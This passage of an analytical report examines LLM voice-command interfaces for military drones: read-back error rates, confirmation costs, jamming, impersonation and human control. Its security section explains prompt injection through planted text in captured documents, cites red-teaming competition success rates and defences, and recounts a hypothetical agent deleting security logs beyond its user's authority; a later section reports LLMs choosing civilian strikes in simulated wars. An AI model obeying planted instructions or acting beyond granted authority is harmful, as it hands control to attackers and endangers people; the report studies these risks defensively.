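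Whether that claim matters depends on where the missing information is. A better model can find information in an earlier message or on the map, and can supply general knowledge, such as the fact that 200 soldiers on a bridge are worth reporting. In those cases, the objection weakens with each new generation of models. But better reading won't recover information that only the officer has, such as the reason for watching the bridge. Sometimes the officer has no answer either, because they never considered what the drone should do about a floating bridge.

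The comparison also overrates programming languages, which force people to be explicit but can't ensure that they are right. Each formal version of Eagle Two's order given earlier had exactly one meaning, and two of the versions were wrong. In a battle management language, "report any vehicle" would be unambiguous but would still leave out the soldiers on foot. The software in DASH-2 produced faulty plans even though it was working from set problems, so bad judgement can persist after loose wording is removed.

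Freestone holds that a machine that only matched the risk armies tolerate between people would be a problem, partly because nobody can discipline a machine or hold it responsible. That is reasonable for high-stakes orders, especially since one misreading could spread through a brigade. For an order such as Eagle Two's, it is more useful to compare the machine with a young soldier at the end of a bad radio link who, like the machine, has never met the officer.

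With a better model, an officer can also improve an order by saying what it is for and how to carry it out. If the officer adds "to warn us of tanks, and don't be seen", which a fixed command list cannot use, an LLM could choose the road bridge, keep the drone at a distance, and report the floating bridge urgently.

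## Which checks catch errors, and how much time do they cost?

A read-back takes a few seconds and catches many transcription errors, but it can't catch an order that the software transcribed correctly but misinterpreted. Catching a misinterpretation takes a back brief, a question or a map that shows what the drone will do. People also miss errors that a check shows them. In one American study, air traffic controllers failed to correct 40 percent of pilots' wrong read-backs. In the illustrative calculation below, a spoken order with a confirmation step takes about half as long as a menu entry, but wrong orders that go undetected can cancel out the time saved.

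### Read-back

If software wrongly transcribes Eagle Two's grid reference as 1234 9678 and reads that back, the officer can hear the wrong digit. But if it transcribes the order correctly and then picks the wrong one of two bridges, the officer won't hear an error, because the read-back still matches the order.

A spoken read-back also hides confusion between phrases that sound alike, such as "hold for Alpha" and "hold four Alpha", which look different on a screen. Even a correct read-back doesn't guarantee the right action. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) describes a pilot who read back the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one.

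Read-backs mainly take up radio time. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix counted about 13 messages per aircraft in approach control, taking 76 seconds of airtime, or roughly six seconds each. The wait for a reply also ties up the channel. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (2017), Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues found that pilots began to answer an instruction to change frequency eight seconds, on average, after the controller began to speak. They also note that a busy channel discourages read-backs, so crews may skip the check when traffic is heaviest. A command interface can keep the check off the radio by reading the order back through the officer's headset before transmitting anything.

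Shorter orders help reduce read-back errors. In the approach-control recordings, instructions with four or more pieces of information accounted for about a quarter of the read-backs but about half of the errors. Eagle Two's order has at least six pieces, so the officer might do better to send the task in one message and the restrictions in the next.

### How often people miss a wrong read-back

Air traffic control provides the best evidence because pilots repeat instructions back, controllers routinely listen for mistakes, and researchers can count the mistakes that controllers miss. Cardosi and colleagues analysed 48 hours of recordings from eight American approach-control facilities. Pilots made 81 read-back errors in response to 9,409 instructions, and controllers did not correct 32 of the errors.

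Controllers missed 55 percent of read-back errors in headings, 50 percent in speeds, 24 percent in radio frequencies and 21 percent in altitudes. The researchers suggest that controllers catch errors in frequencies and altitudes more easily because they assign the same values repeatedly. A grid reference is usually a new number, which makes it more like a heading. In one missed error, the pilot swapped a heading of 310 with a speed of 210, so the read-back contained all the right numbers but two were in the wrong place.

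Miss rates vary with the type of control and the method of counting. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, and Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, summarise several earlier studies:

| Type of control | Wrong read-backs that controllers missed | Reported by |
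|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 study | 11% | Lennertz and colleagues |
| En route, 2016 recordings | 22% (2 of 9) | Lennertz and colleagues |
| Tower | 37% | Helmke and colleagues |
| Approach, 1996 study | 40% (32 of 81) | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Approach, another study | 50% | Helmke and colleagues |
| Approach, a later study | 92% | Chen and colleagues |

The study that reported the 92 percent figure also found about six times as many read-back errors as the other studies, perhaps because it counted them differently. The problem also occurs in military aviation. Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, list unchallenged wrong read-backs among the communication errors that can endanger flights.

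None of these studies tested officers using a command interface, where the roles are reversed and the person who gave the order listens to the software repeat it. People tend to hear what they expect, so an officer who has just given an order may miss an error when it is read back. But an officer confirming one order on a screen has an easier job than a controller handling a dozen aircraft.

### Software that checks read-backs

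A European project called HAAWAII built software that listens to the air traffic controller and the pilot, turns both messages into structured commands, and raises an alert if they differ. Published figures for it vary widely, and a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate from the same test. Helmke and colleagues report that the software caught 81 percent of the errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. In a trial where six controllers staged difficult errors, it caught 80 percent, and 11 percent of its alerts were false. The project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a catch rate of 82 percent, with 67 percent of alerts false. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the work, reports that the software caught over 66 percent of errors and that fewer than half of its alerts were false. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023) reports that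 the machine-learning part alone caught 37 of 87 errors and raised 133 false alarms.

LLMs may do better. In *SCOPE* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues used an LLM and a small classifier together to sort 1,140 Chinese air traffic exchanges into correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard and unknown. The system put 91.05 percent in the right category and produced a valid correction for 96.63 percent of the faulty read-backs. But the system worked from transcripts that trained controllers had typed, and the researchers created the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones.

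About half of those exchanges were correct, compared with about 99 percent on real radio. For example, in 1,000 read-backs with ten errors, software that catches 97 percent of errors but also flags 5 percent of correct read-backs would raise about ten true alerts and 50 false ones. A busy controller would soon start to ignore it.

Many differences between an order and its read-back are harmless. In one exchange that Chen and colleagues studied at New York's Kennedy airport, a pilot left out the direction of a turn and the controller did not correct him or her, possibly because only one direction made sense. Ten retired controllers helped the researchers design a display that shows the instruction beside the read-back and marks the differences in colour. The controllers liked the idea of delaying the alert so that the controller on duty could correct the error first, but they rejected having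 the software suggest what to say.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) ranks read-back errors by their likely consequences. It treats a wrong call sign or a missing altitude, heading or runway as critical, and a dropped condition as less serious. An army would need its own ranking, because dropping "after Alpha calls" from an order to cross a bridge could put Bravo under friendly fire.

Software also has difficulty detecting dropped conditions. HAAWAII's software initially ignored the words "on conversion" in an instruction to resume normal speed, although they meant that the aircraft might have to wait 20 minutes before changing speed. If software drops the condition from its record of the order, it will accept a read-back that omits it.

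### Back briefs and clarifying questions

A back brief restates what an order requires in different words, so it can reveal a misunderstanding. Freestone recommends it as a minimum safeguard for language interfaces, but warns that it slows communication and can't ensure that the software then does what it described.

When the model that misread the order also writes the back brief, the back brief can still sound right for two reasons. The model may paraphrase the officer's words instead of the task record it produced from them, so the summary is accurate but the record is still wrong. Or it may describe the incorrect record in words vague enough to fit both meanings. For example, "Eagle Two will monitor the crossing until 0600 and report traffic" fits either bridge, so an officer thinking of the road bridge will approve it.

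A safer design uses conventional code to write the back brief from the record that will go to the drone, including the details the officer left open. For example, the back brief might read, "Eagle Two will hover in plain view 60 metres from the railway bridge until 0600 local time. It will not report people on foot." This back brief takes about ten seconds to say, and an officer would probably notice at least one of the three mistakes. A second model could also interpret the order independently and flag any disagreement, but models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way.

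A back brief covers only the situations it mentions. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, yet often did something else when the plan no longer fit the situation.

Clarifying questions catch only the ambiguities that the software detects, so they miss any order it misreads with confidence. Each question interrupts the officer, although Freestone expects people to learn from the questions and start giving more precise orders. An officer has to choose when asked "Road bridge or railway bridge?" but may automatically say yes to "Railway bridge, confirm?" Some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back their best guess and rely on the controller to correct it, which is risky when controllers miss so many errors. Asking an officer to approve the software's best guess carries the same risk.

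### Forms and confidence thresholds

A restricted vocabulary or a form with compulsory fields catches missing details and unknown words before a command is carried out. Air traffic control is adopting a version of this, with structured text messages between controllers and cockpits. These messages can't be misheard, and they give the pilot a written copy. However, Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread it. A form also takes time to learn, and Freestone thinks making ordinary users write in a rigid data format would be much like making them learn a programming language.

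With a confidence threshold, the software holds back any order it scores as doubtful and sends the rest. This catches garbled speech and unfamiliar requests but misses wrong orders that get a high confidence score. The delay depends on where designers set the threshold. Suppose 80 of 1,000 orders are wrong. A loose threshold might stop 60 of them and delay 50 correct orders, while a strict one might stop 72 and delay 200 correct orders.

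Deng and colleagues chose the threshold for unfamiliar messages by maximizing the share of those messages caught minus the share of valid messages rejected. The loose threshold scores slightly higher on this measure, at 0.70 against 0.68. But the measure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. For orders to fire, an army might accept delaying 150 more correct orders to stop 12 more wrong ones.

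### Maps, boundaries and a chance to cancel

Showing the parsed order on a map quickly exposes large location errors. On a screen 20 centimetres wide that shows 20 kilometres, a 10-kilometre error moves a point half the screen's width, but a 10-metre error moves it a tenth of a millimetre, which is too small to see. Two bridges 30 metres apart would look like one, so the map should label the marked object by name. A map also doesn't show what counts as a vehicle or how soon the drone should report one. Someone has to look at the map, which is difficult for a patrol leader who chose speech in order to keep watching the road.

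Automatic checks run without human attention and take a fraction of a second. Software can reject a route that crosses a boundary, or a target on a no-strike list, which names places such as hospitals that a force may not attack. These checks catch forbidden orders but miss permitted ones that the officer didn't intend, such as an order to watch the wrong bridge. They also miss a field hospital that opened this morning if nobody has added it to the list. The time these checks take is therefore mostly the work of keeping the data current, plus the delay when an outdated boundary blocks a legitimate order.

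Software can also hold an order for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. This catches slips that the sender notices right after speaking, but not errors that go unnoticed, and it delays every correct order. Eagle Two's flight to the bridge already leaves several minutes to recall the drone, so an extra delay would add little. A delay is more useful before an irreversible action, such as firing a missile, provided that the attack can wait, but an order to cease fire should go through immediately.

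### Training people and models

People rarely practise catching wrong read-backs because they rarely hear one. Chen and colleagues put the rate at about one an hour on each radio frequency. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) proposes a simulated pilot that makes deliberate mistakes, such as answering "turning left" when the trainee has said "turn right". An army could add similar errors to exercises with a voice interface and measure how many its officers catch. This would take training hours, but the measured catch rate would replace the guess in the calculation below.

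Training the model on military speech reduces both mishearing and misreading, as the Singapore results showed for accents. According to Freestone, it also requires giving the model access to more sensitive data. A model that kept learning from each officer might suddenly lose older skills. Freezing the model makes its output more predictable but less flexible, and keeps test results relevant for longer.

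### When does speech stop being worth it?

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. A menu entry takes 40 seconds, a spoken order 12 and the confirmation 8. Eight percent of spoken orders are wrong, the confirmation catches 90 percent of these, and each correction takes 20 seconds. The mean time is:

12 + 8 + (0.08 × 0.90 × 20) = 21.4 seconds

The officer saves 18.6 seconds, nearly half of the menu time, but 0.8 percent of orders still go out wrong. The confirmation could take up to about 26 seconds before speech entry became as slow as the menu, so speech would still be faster with the ten-second back brief.

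The catch rate has little effect on the mean time but a large effect on the number of wrong orders. The last column below shows how much time each wrong order would have to waste to cancel the time saved, assuming that menu entries contain no errors.

| Wrong orders caught | Mean time per order | Wrong orders sent per 1,000 | Time wasted per wrong order that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
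| 99% | 21.6 s | 0.8 | 6.4 hours |
| 90% | 21.4 s | 8 | 39 minutes |
| 60% | 21.0 s | 32 | 10 minutes |
| 45% | 20.7 s | 44 | 7 minutes |

The 60 percent row matches the share of errors that controllers caught in the 1996 approach-control study. At that rate, speech loses more time than it saves if a wrong order wastes more than about ten minutes. A flight to the wrong bridge and back could easily take that long. The 45 percent row assumes that half of the wrong orders are misunderstandings and that the only check is a plain read-back, which catches 90 percent of the misheard orders and none of the misunderstood ones.

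Menu entries contain errors too. If one in 100 is wrong, a spoken order is faster and at least as accurate when the confirmation catches at least 87.5 percent of errors. Confirmation may not be worthwhile for trivial requests. At a 90 percent catch rate, it adds 9.4 seconds to the average order, so it saves time overall only if a wrong order wastes more than about two minutes. These calculations don't apply to an order that could kill the wrong people, because saving time can't make up for that harm.

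### The cost in flexibility

Each of these restrictions removes some of what made natural language attractive, and Freestone considers this trade-off unavoidable. An officer who has to use approved phrases, fill in every field and approve a summary can no longer simply talk to the machine. Stricter systems will also refuse or reroute some legitimate requests.

One reply is that armed forces already accept this delay in radio procedures such as prowords and read-back. Freestone makes a similar point and recommends applying existing C2 procedures to language software.

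The argument for a fixed format is strong for short, dangerous orders, which soldiers already give that way, but weaker for unusual ones. Over the radio, an officer whose order doesn't fit the format can explain it in ordinary words, and a human listener will understand. Software that accepts only the format will reject the explanation. If the permitted phrases become as fixed as a menu, speaking them also has little advantage over using the menu, unless the officer's hands are busy. An army could therefore let officers phrase questions and searches freely, and require a fixed format and a confirmation only for orders that move a vehicle or release a weapon.

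## Can an enemy exploit a language interface?

An enemy can exploit a language interface by jamming the link so that orders arrive damaged or not at all, by imitating someone authorized to give orders, or by planting words that the software will read and mistake for an instruction. Armies have dealt with jamming and imitation for as long as they have used radio. Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, are a newer problem that comes with LLMs. Developers can make these attacks less likely to work, but a British government specialist doubts that anyone can rule them out.

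### Jamming the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the other side uses. If the noise blocks an order completely, the sender gets no acknowledgement and knows to try again. A partly jammed order is more dangerous, because the receiver may act on it without a missing word such as "not". Jamming also tends to come at the worst moment, unlike accidental noise, because the enemy chooses when to start. The number-plate experiment by Janak and colleagues suggests that jamming may disable a voice interface while two radio operators can still understand each other.

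One remedy is to run speech recognition at the speaker's end and transmit the finished record as data. The sender's software adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver discards any message whose checksum doesn't match. Jamming then mostly causes missing orders instead of wrong ones. The record is also much shorter than the speech. For example, eight words spoken in three seconds take 7,200 bits as digital speech at 2,400 bits per second, but about 400 bits as text. The radio could therefore send the text about 18 times in the same airtime, though a powerful jammer would still block every copy.

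Someone has to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends that software agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is sound advice for an office, but a drone that stops and hovers over a battlefield is an easy target, and an enemy who learns that loss of contact halts the drones can halt them all with a jammer. Eagle Two could instead keep watching the bridge and store its reports until contact returns. An armed drone needs a stricter rule, such as flying home without attacking, because it may have missed an order to cease fire.

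An enemy can also overload the software behind the radio. The same guidance describes attacks that use up an agent's computing power or memory. A headquarters that transcribes every transmission it receives could fall behind if an enemy flooded the network with traffic.

### Imitating a commander

In 1942, German counter-intelligence in the Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for Britain's Special Operations Executive, and made him continue transmitting to London. Lauwers left out the security check that was supposed to show he was free. The agency disregarded the omission and kept sending agents, and the Germans arrested dozens of them on arrival.

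An impostor on a voice network used to need fluent language and some knowledge of procedure, and had to be a good mimic to pass as a particular officer. Voice-cloning software can now imitate a speaker from a short recording, and an enemy can record anyone who talks on an unencrypted radio. A language interface makes impersonation easier still, because it accepts ordinary phrasing and the impostor doesn't need to know the system's commands.

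Software that recognises officers by their voices is a weak defence against impersonation. Its designers have to choose how closely a voice must match the stored sample. If they require a close match, the software may reject a frightened officer shouting over an engine, but a looser requirement may let it accept a cloned voice.

Authenticating the sender's equipment is safer. Each radio or headset holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches the message. An enemy without the key can't produce a valid code, and changing "west" to "east" in transit makes the existing code invalid. The message also needs a time or serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine order and send it again the next day. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar system for software agents, which gives each agent its own keys and refuses any agent missing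 from a register. It warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations share them between agents or never change them.

A valid code shows which device sent an order, but not who was holding it. A captured radio keeps producing valid codes until headquarters learns of the loss and cancels the radio's key, and captors can force a prisoner to transmit, as they did with Lauwers. The code also can't show that the order matches what the officer said. If an open microphone picks up a voice from a nearby loudspeaker, or the recogniser mishears a digit, the device will still attach a valid code to the resulting order.

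### When information becomes an order

A headquarters might use one LLM both to interpret orders and to summarise radio intercepts, captured documents and news reports. An enemy who suspects this can plant instructions in material the LLM is likely to process. If a captured document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the LLM may follow it instead of summarising it.

Older software has a similar weakness, but programmers know how to fix it. David C compares the two weaknesses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A website may ask visitors for their names and paste the answers into a database command. If a visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the answer separately, so the database can never treat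 the answer as a command.

An LLM does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the officer's order and the captured document as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. In David C's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction for the recruiter's software to approve the application.

This complicates the best reply to Freestone's case against natural language, because an enemy may be able to plant text in the radio log and recent reports that give an LLM its context. Freestone adds that an enemy can also plant text before an army buys the model, in the public material from which the model learns.

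An enemy may want information more than control of a vehicle. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) warns that prompt injection matters far more when an LLM has access to classified information. It also notes that some unclassified facts become classified when combined. An interface that searches several databases at once is good at combining facts, so it could leak a secret that no single database contains.

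Deleting the document may not remove the instructions planted in it. A Center for Internet Security report, described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), found that such instructions can stay in a database, affect later sessions and reach other applications.

### How far can developers reduce the risk?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a public competition in which people tried to hijack LLM agents by planting instructions in the data the agents processed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (March 2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack met a test of concealment. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across the models. NIST, the American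 standards institute, helped to analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

An enemy can keep trying, so even a 0.5 percent success rate is a risk. For example, if each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 139 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and about 600 would give a 95 percent chance. At 8.5 percent, reaching those same chances would take eight and 34 attempts. The competition favoured attackers by letting them see the whole conversation, which an enemy outside a headquarters normally couldn't do. But an intelligence service could work on one target for much longer than a contestant could. The agents in the competition used software tools, wrote code or operated computers, so the rates don't apply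 directly to drones.

The best attacks also succeed far more often than the average. In a month-long competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 LLMs, and a little over 3 percent succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the benchmark's attacks succeeded nearly every time against all the agents they tested. An enemy who finds wording that works may therefore be able to reuse it. In the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Several of the military interfaces described earlier use commercial LLMs, so an enemy might be able to practise attacks on the same model or a closely related one.

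A more capable model won't necessarily resist attacks better, since resistance in the 2026 competition depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. An army therefore has to test each model it considers, and keep testing. NIST advised in an earlier post that tests need to adapt, because attackers can find new weaknesses in systems that withstand known attacks.

The Center for Internet Security likewise concluded that training models to resist prompt injection helps but doesn't protect them sufficiently. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because LLMs don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, and training and filters only add that distinction afterward. Models released since these tests may resist better, but his argument would apply to them too. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may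 be a poor use for an LLM.

### Keeping orders apart from information

Since the LLM may fail, the software around it has to provide much of the protection. ASD's ACSC recommends dividing duties between agents in roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a headquarters, one LLM could read intercepts and captured documents but be unable to send tasks. It would pass on only fixed fields, such as a place, a time and a type of vehicle. Another program would accept orders only from authenticated officers. A planted sentence then could not reach a drone, because no field could hold it.

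The enemy could still plant a false sighting that fits the fields, and an officer might send Eagle Two to look for tanks that don't exist. Armies have always faced that kind of deception, and they check for it by comparing sources.

Separating information from orders also makes the software somewhat less convenient. An officer who says "send a drone to the place in that intercept" wants the software to turn information into an order. The software could copy the location into a draft task, mark it as coming from an enemy message, and wait for the officer's approval.

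### Limiting what the software can do

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who hijacks an LLM can use every tool connected to it. A buyer can apply this by asking what an enemy could do with those tools. For Anura in a combat vehicle, they would include the radios, cameras and drones, but not the gun.

David C also likes a rule from a social media discussion that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under that rule, software that had just read an enemy document could do little more than summarise it. The Record reports that the person who proposed it acknowledged the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

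The software should also act only on orders that the speaker has the authority to give. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical case in which an insider asks a maintenance agent to install an update and delete some security logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs because it has access to them, although the insider has no authority over them. In an army, a driver could similarly redirect the company's drones if the software checked only its own permission to move them. It should check the speaker's authority for every order, because a check at start-up won't catch a permission that headquarters has since withdrawn.

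An enemy who hijacks the interface can do harm even if its permissions are narrow. If Eagle Two may fly anywhere west of the river, the enemy can send it to watch an empty field there. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed commands in the logs may reveal them. A successful attack is harder to spot, because the log shows a trusted program doing something it had permission to do.

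### Forged orders between people

Freestone compares malicious prompts with false commands on a radio network, which can fool people too. But a soldier who picks up an enemy leaflet that says "withdraw" knows who wrote it and doesn't obey, whereas an LLM can mistake such text for a real order. A soldier may also notice that an order doesn't sound like the colonel and ask why the orders have changed. Freestone argues that agents accept the same language as people but have none of people's natural defences against deception.

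Software has an advantage over people against impostors because it can reject every order that lacks a valid code, at any hour, even when the caller sounds senior and angry. London had a security check in 1942, but its staff disregarded the warning.

One instruction planted in a document could work in every headquarters that runs the same model and receives that document, whereas a forged radio order misleads only the people who receive it. Freestone also warns that malicious text can copy itself from one LLM agent to the next, and recommends that the Australian Army prohibit agents from communicating with each other. That rule could exclude multi-model designs such as Fury. Restricting the models' messages to fixed fields would be a less drastic precaution.

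### Working without the interface

A headquarters needs another way to send orders when jamming blocks the interface or the staff suspect that an enemy has hijacked it. The simplest fallback is to switch off the LLM and keep the map and menus. This fits advice from ASD's ACSC that a system should keep some functions when others fail. If the data link also fails, the staff can use voice radio, field telephones or messengers. An enemy may jam a protected link to push people onto an unprotected one, so the fallback needs its own authentication.

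It will also be slower. At the speeds in the earlier illustrative calculation, an operator with 100 orders to send would need about 67 minutes by menu instead of 36 by voice. A headquarters that had cut its staff because the interface saved time would fall behind just as the enemy attacked. Armies can measure this delay by switching the interface off without warning during exercises.

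## Does a person still control the decision?

A person controls a decision only if their judgement can change the outcome. An officer who presses "approve" gives formal consent, but may have had only five seconds to think, a one-line summary to go on and no way to call the drone back. U.S. policy requires weapons to allow for human judgement, but does not specify how much time or information that judgement needs. In experiments with other kinds of automation, people often followed a machine's wrong advice. There is little public evidence on whether officers do the same with an LLM.

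### Approval and effective control

To control a decision effectively, a person needs time, information, understanding and the power to stop the action. Suppose Falcon Six, a fictional armed drone, is circling near a road bridge, and a message appears at headquarters: "Three tanks at the road bridge. Strike?"

The officer needs enough time to look at the drone's video and, if it is unclear, radio the patrol that reported the tanks. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, describes a targeting decision that an officer has only seconds to authorise. The officer also needs the information behind the summary, such as whether the patrol said "possibly three" and whether anyone has checked for friendly units nearby.

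To control the decision, an officer must understand what an approval will do. An officer who thinks it covers three tanks, when it also covers any tank that arrives in the next 20 minutes, does not understand it. The officer must also be able to refuse, and to cancel after approving. Jamming can block a cancellation, and a superior who demands a written explanation for every refusal can deter officers from refusing.

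A person can stay in control without approving every action. A warship's crew has no time to discuss how to respond to each incoming missile, so they decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic defences and what those defences may fire at. The crew can make these decisions under less pressure, but the decisions cover only the situations they foresaw.

Armed forces call an arrangement "human in the loop" when the machine waits for a person to act, and "human on the loop" when the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. Neither label shows whether that person has what they need to control the decision effectively.

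### Purpose, limits and smooth summaries

A language interface can strengthen control because it lets an officer add a purpose and limits that a menu has no place for, such as "ask me before you cross the river". A transcript preserves those words for the next shift and any later investigation. The officer can also question a plan in ordinary language, for example asking which civilians live near the target.

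In *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, Delaporte (2026) shares Laird's hope that such tools will help junior commanders act within the commander's intent. Delaporte wants people to keep making the final decision, but asks how much software that selects and words their information will change the way they decide.

Fluent wording is part of that problem. If a patrol reports "possibly three tanks, might be ours" and the software writes "Three tanks are stationary at the ford", the officer sees neither of the patrol's doubts. With a garbled radio message, the officer can hear that it may be unreliable. A summary could keep the patrol's qualifying words and link to the recording, but the officer would still need time to listen to it.

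The number of machines also matters, because an orchestrator is meant to let one person direct many. If each of 20 drones needs a decision every five minutes, for example, the operator has 15 seconds per decision. An operator who has approved 200 sound proposals in a row may also pay less attention to the next one, having learned that "yes" is nearly always right.

### Reviewing 300 options

Planning software adds to the load. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced some 300 options per problem. If an officer spent ten seconds on each option, reviewing those for a single problem would take 50 minutes. Reviewing the roughly 6,000 that one tool produced in an hour would take nearly 17 hours. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read a plan, let alone check its fuel and timing. Nobody gave these tools spoken orders, but an interface that lets officers request plans in a sentence would make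 such volumes easier to produce.

Claims about finding targets raise the same difficulty. Delaporte quotes the writer Alex Hollings, who says the Maven Smart System can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of 20 dividing them equally would have 72 seconds for each. His figure is a maximum capacity, so it doesn't show that any headquarters has worked at that pace.

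The natural reply is that a commander doesn't need to see 300 options. Staffs have long discarded most of their ideas and brought two or three to the commander, and software can likewise rank its options and show the top three. Reviewing those at ten seconds each takes half a minute, or the commander can spend five minutes and examine them properly.

Showing the officer only the top three options solves the workload problem, but much of the decision now depends on the ranking. The officer chooses from 1 percent of the options, and whoever wrote the ranking rule has already excluded the rest. If the rule ranks faster plans higher, the top three might all send the same aircraft by slightly different routes, while a slower plan that spares a nearby apartment block ranks 40th. With a human staff, a commander can ask why they dropped an idea, and knows from experience which officers favor speed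 too much.

The ranking also has to remove plans that won't work. The Department of War reported 70 percent validity for one DASH-2 case. At that rate, if the ranking couldn't detect invalid plans and errors were independent, a set of three plans would include at least one invalid plan about two times in three. At 90 percent validity, a set would include at least one about one time in four.

Designers can give some of the choice back to the officer. They can show three different kinds of plan, display the criteria used to rank them, and let the officer change those criteria by asking for the plan with the lowest expected civilian harm. A headquarters can also audit the discarded options. Suppose an officer would have preferred 5 percent of them to anything in the top three. A random sample of 20 would contain at least one of these about 64 percent of the time, and looking at each option for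 10 seconds would take 200 seconds in total. That is too long for many battles, but the audit would work well after an exercise.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

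Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft. Participants then received advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

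The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show whether a short introductory course would leave officers more trusting than no course. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results don't give an error rate for officers.

Trained soldiers made fatal errors with an automated system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

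On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer responding to an apparent missile attack ordered launchers brought to readiness but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched. The people who heard the order understood it, but they did not understand what it would cause the system to do in that mode, and better speech recognition would not have given them that understanding.

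There is much less evidence on officers who take advice from an LLM. The Department of War reports that DASH-2 kept people at the centre of the process, and an officer who took part thought the tools improved performance without any loss of operator judgement. But the account gives no figure for how often participants accepted a faulty option. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in an LLM's plans, giving the plans to serving officers under realistic time limits, and counting the errors they approved. No such trial seems to be public.

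### What three LLMs chose in a simulated war

The harm automation bias can do depends on what the software proposes. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated air wars, 30 for each model. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and armed forces). The crisis was the same in every simulation except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

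All three models attacked purely civilian targets in some runs:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian-target strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

In the count of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear. The region made little difference. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll for these strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Software that revises a plan over many exchanges may therefore suggest more harmful strikes in later answers than in its first.

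If every nation used all three choices in every turn, a run contained 252 choices. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets, so a program choosing at random would have picked about 42 such strikes per run. Compared with that figure, the counts show that the models mostly avoided them. But if a model proposes bombing a refugee camp or a hospital even occasionally, the person reviewing its proposals needs to be alert enough to notice.

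Half of the listed actions were strikes, which probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The experiment had no human players for comparison and no officer reviewing the choices. It therefore measures what unmodified models might suggest, and can't be used to predict what a headquarters would do with a model adapted for military use. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark on newer ones.

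### What U.S. policy requires

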